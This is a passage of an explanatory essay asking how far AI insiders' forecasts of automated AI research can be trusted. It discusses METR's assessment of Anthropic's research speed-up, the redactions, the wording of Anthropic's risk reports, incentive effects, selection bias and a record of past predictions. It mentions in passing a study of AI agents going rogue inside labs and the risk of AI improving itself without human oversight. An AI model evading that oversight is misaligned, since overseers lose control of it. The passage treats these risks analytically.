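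Narayanan and colleagues doubted that technical expertise gives insiders much advantage in forecasting AI. They argued that universities have as much of it as companies do, and that forecasting AI mostly involves crude extrapolation of trends, which doesn't require deep expertise. Business and society also shape what happens. The progress of self-driving cars, for example, depended partly on whether the public would tolerate experiments on its roads. Narayanan and colleagues thought engineers overemphasise the technical side and so become overconfident. They added that insiders have a commercial interest in what they predict.

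The argument that outsiders catch up within a few months is strongest for models' abilities. Outsiders can test a model once the company releases it, or once a competitor releases one that is about as good. But a company also knows how quickly its researchers work, what slows them down, and other details of how it makes its models. Releasing a model reveals little of this, so outsiders may not find out in a few months, or ever. This gap matters more now than it did in 2024, when AI did much less of the research, and it matters a great deal for forecasts of when AI will automate the research process itself.

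### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor still want outsiders to check companies' claims. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not clearly explained what counted as human help and had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they also thought the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. That same month they wrote that adversaries could match the best AI "within months", so they still seem to think technical leads are short.

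In September Narayanan thanked Anthropic for publishing its chart of how much research AI was doing, but disagreed with people who saw it as a sign of an intelligence explosion. He compared research to software, where a year earlier many people had expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams had since reached that point but were releasing software only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expected the same in research, with AI taking over any task that people could specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between.

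He also described a paradox in science, where individual researchers have become more productive but overall progress has slowed by most measures. People notice their own productivity immediately, but progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If this applies to AI companies, their staff could be right that they are getting much more done but wrong that AI is advancing much faster. To find out, someone would have to measure how quickly the models are improving.

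### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to do this between August 12 and October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) described the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR said it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could decline requests for information. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) noted that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

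The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic's scores would rise almost as much in one year as they previously did in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only possible errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look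 larger than it was.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would cast doubt on the 1.9 estimate, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies could understate its progress.

Most of the METR team accepted the overall estimate of a doubling, partly because of evidence they could not publish. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it may not extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

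METR was much less sure why progress had sped up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the reason. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled and that share is right, then on a simple reading the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

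Insiders did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so outsiders had no settled inside view to defer to on that question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

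METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. They watch the systems every day, so their prediction is probably better informed than an outsider's guess, but METR could not confirm it by measuring past progress.

### What the unreleased models added

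Unreleased models made it less plausible that Anthropic's exceptionally strong Mythos Preview model was a single big jump, after which progress might return to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have thought that Mythos Preview was a single jump, and Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that Anthropic's own technical reports had suggested this too.

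The number changed only slightly, but its implications for 2027 changed more. If there was a single jump, 2027 should look much like the years before Mythos. If the faster trend has lasted, 2027 should be another fast year. Only people with access to the unreleased models could have seen this evidence at the time, so it is a clear example of private information that matters for a timeline.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise counts against the view that outside experts can do about as well without private data. Mowshowitz found it strange, because people at the companies had been saying loudly that what they saw pointed to short timelines. On this question, outsiders who believed these insiders would have done better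 than those who relied on Greenblatt. But this is one case, and it concerned the speed of work already under way, which insiders are best placed to see.

Outsiders can also learn a lot once a company publishes useful figures. In July Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code. He assumed that the code was as good and concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He needed no secret data for this estimate. Some of his colleagues disagreed with it, and more output per researcher doesn't mean equally faster progress. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, likewise extrapolated from Anthropic's published automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

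Todd's calculation supports the claim that extrapolation requires little technical skill, but it depended on figures that Anthropic had published. Anthropic described some of the data in its June essay as previously unreported, so until then only insiders could have made the same calculation.

Testing released models is also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on these models, adds in its full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Insiders have the same difficulty, since Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of its own benchmarks. But insiders can also watch what the models do in their daily work.

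### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building models) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

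Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and wrote that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

The explanation is plausible, but it means that secrecy will probably be worst where forecasters most need data. A company that knows what is slowing its research knows something valuable about its timeline, and a competitor could use the same information to catch up. METR had less trouble earlier in the year with a different subject. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted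 nothing important to its conclusions.

Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR, more than METR itself considered ideal. Bot Mutiny lists several facts that bear on that trust. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

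Even so, the assessment is better evidence than an employee's word, because METR chose its own methods, reached its own conclusions, and explained how it could be wrong. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let legislators see the evidence even if the public could not.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Brinsa quotes the public text of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models, in which the company credited AI with a large speed-up in research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

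The private version, which METR read, had a different emphasis. It put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

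The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have been just as consistent with an estimate of 1.3, and readers could not tell which it reflected. This mattered because a doubling is also part of Anthropic's formal test for dramatic acceleration. A legislator who read only the public version could have thought the company was comfortably below that level, while its staff were unsure whether they had already passed it.

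In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

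Here outsiders were at a disadvantage because of Anthropic's choice of words. Insiders knew that their estimate was close to an important threshold, and the public did not learn this for almost three months. The insiders had no special knowledge of the future, and even their measurement of the present was not very precise.

### OpenAI's figures on its agents

OpenAI has also published internal data on its research. In September it argued that the public can't have a meaningful say in AI's development without understanding how AI is driving research inside frontier labs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's agents as producing over three days' worth of research for each human day.

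On its own, that ratio doesn't show how the agents' success depends on the length or difficulty of a task, which matters for a forecast of full automation. Success rates could mislead too. If a company reported that its agents' success rate on tasks lasting a few hours had risen from 25% to 50%, that rise would understate the improvement if researchers had given the agents harder tasks as they improved, and overstate it if researchers had learned to avoid tasks at which agents fail. Outsiders would need to know how the mix of tasks had changed to tell which effect was larger.

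The success rate on single tasks is also a poor guide to success on longer projects. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and nobody steps in after a failure. The agents would complete the whole project about 3% of the time (0.5 to the fifth power), which is far too rarely to replace researchers. But at the earlier rate of 25% per task, they would have completed it only about 0.1% of the time, so doubling the success rate on single tasks would make them 32 times as likely to finish the project.

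OpenAI's ratio described its position in mid-August, and the company published it on September 6, so on this measure OpenAI was only about three weeks ahead of the public. This short lead fits the 2024 essay well. But the lead was short because OpenAI chose to publish, and Anthropic chose not to publish much of the evidence METR had seen.

### How much faster are researchers working?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason. During the period covered by its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR found that developers using early-2025 AI tools felt faster but took 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, but the finding shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

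Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, tried to work out the answer from METR's public estimate. She started with the fact that models improve through both more training compute and better methods. Their growth rates add up:

total growth = growth from compute + growth from better methods

Suppose compute and better methods each used to contribute half of the total. If the total doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to contribute three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

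Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. Cotra assumed that their work and this computing power matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She raised this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and the rest take more work.

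Her result is close to the staff's estimate of 12, which makes that estimate somewhat more believable. But she called her figure very uncertain, and it depends on her assumption about how much experiments matter. Her calculation also shows that large gains in personal productivity can come with a much smaller gain in overall progress. An employee could truthfully report working ten times as fast while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

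### From the present to a forecast

Insiders clearly know more about the present, because they see new models first and know what their colleagues are working on. It is less clear how much this helps them predict when AI will automate research. Narayanan and colleagues called a few months' advantage minor, but they had three-year forecasts in mind. Three months is about 8% of three years but 25% of one year. And if AI is advancing twice as fast as before, a company's three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace.

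Their argument has a good reply when the forecast covers only a year or two. A forecaster has to estimate how far away the milestone is and how fast AI is approaching it, and a company can measure the speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claim that AI had done so, says that a true fourfold gain would "radically shorten" the writer's timelines. The writer thought such a gain very unlikely at the time, but accepted in advance that a fact about the present could change a forecast. Cotra thought METR's findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, and several forecasters moved their dates after reading the findings.

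The table shows how much the speed of progress matters. Each row assumes the milestone was a given number of years away at the old pace, and each column assumes progress continues at a constant multiple of that pace. The multiples come from METR's estimates.

| Distance at the old pace | 1.1 times as fast | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
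| 4 years | 3.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 9.1 years | 7.1 years | 5.3 years | 3.4 years |

Someone who thinks the milestone is four years away at the old pace would expect it in late 2028 or early 2029 if progress is 1.9 times as fast, but not until mid-2030 if it is only 1.1 times as fast. Private evidence that narrows the range of speeds would therefore be very useful in judging Clark's forecast for the end of 2028. It would not show which row is right, because that depends on how much of the remaining work today's methods can automate. Narayanan's argument about the tasks in between implies that the milestone could be a long way off.

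The table also assumes a constant speed, which becomes less plausible further into the future. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year depends on the speedup compounding, with each round of research producing better AI for the next. Progress could also slow if chips run short, governments intervene or useful ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff may know more than outsiders about their next few models and the chips they have ordered, but they have no data on later events, such as which laws Congress will pass in 2029.

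For some milestones the outside world matters even sooner. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed Narayanan's idea that many AI products need testing in real conditions, where developers have to wait for failures to learn from and people may not want to be test subjects. A self-driving car needs public roads, while much AI research can happen inside a company's data centres. Insiders' knowledge should therefore help more in predicting when AI will automate their own research than when it will transform hospitals or transport.

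## How do incentives and selection affect what insiders say?

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent US regulators draft documents for selling shares to the public. Three days later it published the essay in which Clark and a co-author warned that AI might soon build its own successors. The Miami Herald pointed out that this timing makes the warning harder to interpret. A company about to sell shares gains if investors think its product will soon be far more powerful. But Anthropic also asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and investors don't usually pay more for a company that might have to stop work.

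Insiders face several other pressures too. Some push them to name earlier dates, and others to name later ones or none.

### Investors, shares and recruits

The need to raise money mostly favours early dates. AI companies pay for computing power long before they earn the money back, and investors are more likely to fund this if they expect a breakthrough soon. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October version of the share-sale documents that the company's core business plan is for AI to improve AI. He also took Anthropic to be claiming that it would lose to its rivals if this failed.

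The need for money encourages a company to describe powerful AI as close but not as deadly, because investors are less keen to hear that the product might kill them. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had considerably played down the danger in the same documents, mentioning the risk to humanity's survival only briefly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered a mock legal warning that there was "no guarantee" the company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse.

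Employees who own shares have a similar stake. Even those who never meet an investor have a financial reason to hope for an early date, and that hope can influence an honest forecast.

Companies also compete for researchers, and short timelines can help them recruit. Someone who thinks the decisive work will happen in the next two years has a good reason to join now instead of finishing a doctorate. At Anthropic, even warnings may help with hiring. The website The State of AI describes Anthropic as a lab that deliberately recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously, and such people may prefer an employer that talks about that risk openly.

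Economists have measured how much a financial stake can affect professional opinions. When a company first sells shares, analysts at the bank that manages the sale then advise investors on whether to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared these analysts with others whose banks had no part in the sale. Analysts at the lead banks issued about 50% more buy recommendations, and the shares they recommended performed worse than those recommended by unconnected analysts. Investors only partly discounted the conflicted advice.

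Michaely and Womack could detect the bias because they could compare the analysts with unconnected ones and check both against later share prices. Nobody can check a forecast about 2028 yet, but METR provides a comparison for claims about the present, since its staff saw much of Anthropic's internal evidence. Judging by Anthropic's August risk report and METR's review of it, Anthropic appears to have been the more cautious of the two.

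### Influence over regulation

An early date also makes a company's proposals for regulation seem more urgent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legal speed limits "regulatory capture". The charge is usually that a leading company exaggerates a danger so that the government will adopt rules its smaller rivals can't afford. If Anthropic is doing this, Baird was wrong to treat its warnings as statements against interest.

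The charge fits some proposals better than others. A start-up would find it harder than Anthropic to pay for outside audits. But a limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve would mainly restrict the companies that build them and give everyone else time to catch up. Such a limit could still suit a leading company that feared losing its position anyway. Outsiders therefore need to consider whom each rule would burden before they treat support for it as a statement against interest.

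A company that wants no new rules at all has the opposite incentive, to describe full automation as distant or easy to manage.

### Reasons to say less

Confidentiality mainly hides insiders' reasons. Employees promise to protect company secrets, and much of the best evidence about timelines is secret. Some also keep quiet by choice. A researcher who expects early automation because two techniques work well together could bring the date forward by explaining this in public. Sceptics have no such worry, so they may publish detailed arguments while the people who disagree with them appear to have none. Employees could reduce this problem by publishing their probabilities and estimating how much of their view depends on reasons they can't share.

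Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he expected this to cost him shares that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares away. Such an agreement could distort public debate in either direction, because it would silence employees who thought the company was exaggerating as well as those who thought it was hiding how close automation was.

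Fear of seeming alarmist pushes people towards later dates or vaguer language. Coxon's account of senior staff who sounded calmer in public than in private may be an example. Companies also have a more practical reason to be cautious about some claims. Rijo notes that Anthropic will trigger extra safety rules if it concludes that AI has dramatically accelerated its progress, as its safety policy defines this. The company therefore has a reason to conclude that this hasn't happened yet. That might explain its careful wording in August, but an honest estimate just below two could also explain it.

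### Statements that cost the speaker

Coxon left Anthropic shortly before it was due to sell shares. Start-ups usually give no shares to employees who leave within a year of being promised them. If Anthropic followed this practice, Coxon earned no shares in his four months there and gave up whatever he would have received by staying. His resignation therefore seems unlikely to have been an attempt to raise the share price. The State of AI also called it implausible that Anthropic had arranged the episode, since no bank managing such a sale would want headlines in which a senior safety researcher says there is no plan.

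The cost of leaving is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

Anthropic made a more surprising statement in its own name on November 2, when it amended the list of risks in its share-sale documents. The new text said that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more of the passage. Anthropic based the warning on the models it expected to build next, and had not found that any existing model met the definition. It also admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its research in the past, and that this could happen again.

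Such a statement carries more weight than a blog post because, under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in these documents, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by making the statement if its internal estimates had not supported it at all.

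But companies have much more to fear from leaving a risk out than from including one that never materialises, so their lawyers tend to list almost everything. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The word "may" makes a warning even safer to include. 凤凰网 reported that sceptics see a share-sale document as partly promotional. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI improving AI, so a warning that this improvement is about to speed up could attract the investors it is supposed to caution.

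The timing suggests that Anthropic also added the sentence because leaving the subject out would have been hard to defend. Anthropic added it a week after the first public version, and METR published its assessment three days later. Anthropic had already gone through METR's text to make its redactions, so it probably knew what investors were about to read.

Even so, the sentence is good evidence that Anthropic's internal estimates were near the threshold. It is weaker evidence about full automation, which is a separate milestone. The Chinese headline, which translates roughly as "Anthropic warns: recursive self-improvement is close at hand", does not make this distinction. In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

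### Are former employees freer to speak?

Former employees no longer depend on the company for their salary or promotion, and Kokotajlo resigned partly for this reason. But they usually find new work, which brings new incentives. Kokotajlo's nonprofit built its reputation on forecasts of very rapid progress, and it would probably attract less attention if he decided automation was thirty years away. Sutskever and Schulman, both formerly of OpenAI, went on to start-ups that need investors. Other former employees still own shares in the company they left.

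Current and former employees face different pressures, so a forecast they share is harder to dismiss as a product of those pressures. Clark helps run an AI company, while Kokotajlo wants the government to restrict such companies, yet both think automated AI research is likely within a few years. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if their backgrounds were less similar, but both worked at OpenAI and took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously long before most people did.

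### Who joins and who speaks

People who expect fast progress have more reason to work at a frontier lab than people who expect AI to stall. Because of this selection, lab staff would expect earlier dates than other researchers even if nobody had paid or pressured them to. Even an insider who sacrifices a lot to resign may have this bias, because sincere people can have it too.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looks for this bias in a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. The median person working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI researchers in turn expected it sooner than people outside the field, though that difference was less clear because the samples were small. Of the statements made since 2000, 13 came from people working on AGI, 16 from other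 AI researchers and 12 from everyone else.

AI Impacts cautioned that expertise could also explain the gap. People who work on general AI may expect it sooner because they know more about it, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take. It therefore treated two decades as roughly the largest likely effect of selection.

The evidence is also old. Researchers assembled the original collection around 2012, years before the first large language models, when typical forecasts were decades away, so it would be a mistake to correct Clark's forecast by adding twenty years. But optimists still distort the public picture when they make more of the predictions. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI researchers of some kind.

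A made-up example shows how selection can build up in stages. Suppose 20% of qualified researchers expect early automation, and they are four times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Half of the lab's researchers will then expect it, even if working there changes nobody's mind. If that half is also three times as likely as their colleagues to speak in public, they will make up 75% of the lab voices that outsiders hear. The 20% may still be right, but their larger share of the public voices gives outsiders no extra reason to think so.

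Departures complicate this selection effect, since a lab can lose both people who come to doubt that AI will advance quickly and people who become too frightened to continue. Outsiders could learn more from researchers who joined as sceptics and changed their minds because of what they saw, since hiring that favours optimists can't explain their new view.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a much harsher argument in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She thought several pressures were pushing public opinion towards short timelines and had misled many people without technical knowledge. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict, within about ten years. She also analysed critical replies to Gary Marcus on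 Twitter, which she thought showed pressure against expressing doubts about AI. She called the situation a scam without claiming that everyone involved was lying, and compared it to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not its founder admits to himself what he is doing.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, objected that this blurred the difference between fraud and honest but biased reasoning. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. He also thought she had examined only one side. He argued that somebody could write an equally convincing essay about the pressures towards long timelines, so readers should not change their minds because of hers.

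Other readers suggested points for such an essay. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement about AI collapsed, as it had before. Another pointed out that nonprofits and universities have their own incentive to call a new technology dangerous, because it creates demand for their advice. Taylor accepted that researchers also felt pressure to hold mainstream views, including medium and long timelines. But she thought it was reasonable to describe only one set of pressures, just as a lawyer presents one side of a case.

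One participant in the discussion expected in 2019 that the excitement would end in a crash. Six years later, the same person returned and said that the people promoting AI had been right that it was underrated, "whatever their incentives". Taylor may have described the pressures accurately, but people under pressure to make a claim can still be right.

### How much should a biased forecast count?

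Alexander supported his objection with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose you think AI has a 30% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, and an insider tells you it will happen by then. How much you should change your estimate depends on how much more likely the insider is to say this if it is true than if it is false.

Take an insider with little bias, who would say "soon" with probability 0.9 if automation really is coming by then and 0.3 if it isn't. Your new probability is:

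(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

Now suppose the insider works for a company that is raising money, and would say "soon" with probability 0.97 if it is true and 0.7 if it is false. By the same calculation, your probability after hearing "soon" should be only 37%. If that insider says "later" instead, it should fall to 4%. The table also includes a third speaker, who fears seeming alarmist and says "soon" only when the evidence is very strong. All the probabilities are invented.

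| Speaker | Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Your probability after "soon" | Your probability after "later" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% | 6% |
| Leans towards "soon" | 0.97 | 0.7 | 37% | 4% |
| Leans towards "later" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% | 15% |

The fundraiser's forecast is still evidence. It would be uninformative only if the fundraiser were as likely to say "soon" when it was false as when it was true, and then an initial estimate of 30% should stay at 30%. The cautious speaker's "soon" is much stronger evidence than anyone else's, though a cautious "later" is weaker evidence.

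To use the table, an outsider must decide which way the speaker leans, which depends partly on the audience. An executive seeking investment probably belongs in the second row. The same executive explaining why extra safety rules don't apply yet may belong in the third. Anthropic's November filing is hard to place because a legal duty to disclose risks makes a company readier to warn of things that may not happen, while the burdens of crossing its own threshold make it slower to admit that it is close. Two senators who agree on every figure in the table could still reach very different estimates if they put the filing in different rows.

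## How accurate have insiders' past predictions been?

Two senators who disagree about which way an insider is biased could check that person's past predictions. The record for AI is short because most insiders' forecasts have no date or a date that is still years away. The table lists eight statements whose dates have passed or will pass within about a year.

| Speaker | Made | Statement | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
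|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, at Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Clear miss |
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Broadly right |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 to 2027 | Partly there, still open |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed, though Anthropic came close by May 2026 |
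| Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Close at Anthropic, but not across the industry |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern (a target) | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI capable of very small discoveries | 2026 | Far exceeded |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

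### The share of code that AI writes

Amodei made his best-known prediction in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

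He expected AI to write 90% of code, but said only that it "may" write "essentially all" of it. Fortune (2025) quoted the "may" correctly in its story, but its photo caption reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code written everywhere, he was clearly wrong, as a columnist at The Information concluded in September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested a more generous reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. About seven months after the prediction, the writer's understanding was that AI wrote roughly half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counts all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

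That October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90% of all the company's code, he replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood's writer believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and thought Amodei should have corrected the record more clearly, since journalists had understandably reported his first answer.

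Estimates of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes kept rising. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while Anthropic gave 70% to 90%. By May, according to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. The company's leaders had said 90% or more, but they were counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its lower figure conservative, partly because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

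On the generous reading, Amodei's prediction came roughly true after about 14 months instead of three to six. Redwood's writer had guessed nine to fifteen months. AI's share of code across the industry was far lower. Fortune's January article gave a figure of about 29% for Python functions written by American programmers on GitHub.

The figure also meant less than it seemed to. When Fortune reported the prediction in 2025, it said the change could eliminate thousands of jobs. Redwood's writer thought that even if AI really did write 90% of code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Kwa later estimated a larger gain for Anthropic's researchers but raised a similar problem: AI may speed up low-stakes coding more than twentyfold, even though that code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as the usual kind.

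In January 2026 Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work, which puts the deadline at January 2027. AI may be doing most of that work at some companies by then, but it looks unlikely to be doing all of it, given that OpenAI's agents were still failing about three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

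### Powerful AI by early 2027

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the announcement on its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", which turned a possibility into an expectation and removed most of 2027. The announcement cited Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay had said only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

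A third version, also in the submission, says powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Within days, Amodei gave a fourth at the Council on Foreign Relations. He expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two, three or "maybe four years", with 70% or 80% confidence. This version is the easiest to score because it has a probability, but nobody can score it as wrong until March 2029.

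Anthropic did at least define its term, so outsiders can compare today's models with the definition. It has four parts:

- **Intellect that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.** AI has reached this level in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science. The case is much weaker for biology and engineering.
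- **The ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work.** Agents already operate browsers, files and programs, though "every" is a high bar.
- **Working alone for hours, days or even weeks, and asking for clarification when needed.** METR found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and OpenAI reports success on some tasks of a few days. Weeks remain unproven.
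- **Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.** Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that advanced robotics "might quickly follow" self-improving AI, which suggests that it regarded robotics as lagging behind.

Someone who requires all four parts in full would say that powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026, while someone impressed mainly by mathematics might say that it nearly had. In August of that year, Anthropic's website said that the company expected such systems "in the next few years", which suggests that it also thought they were still to come. The firm version of the prediction has a few months left, but the submission's own version can hardly be proved wrong because it is qualified with "could" and "as soon as".

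### OpenAI's research intern

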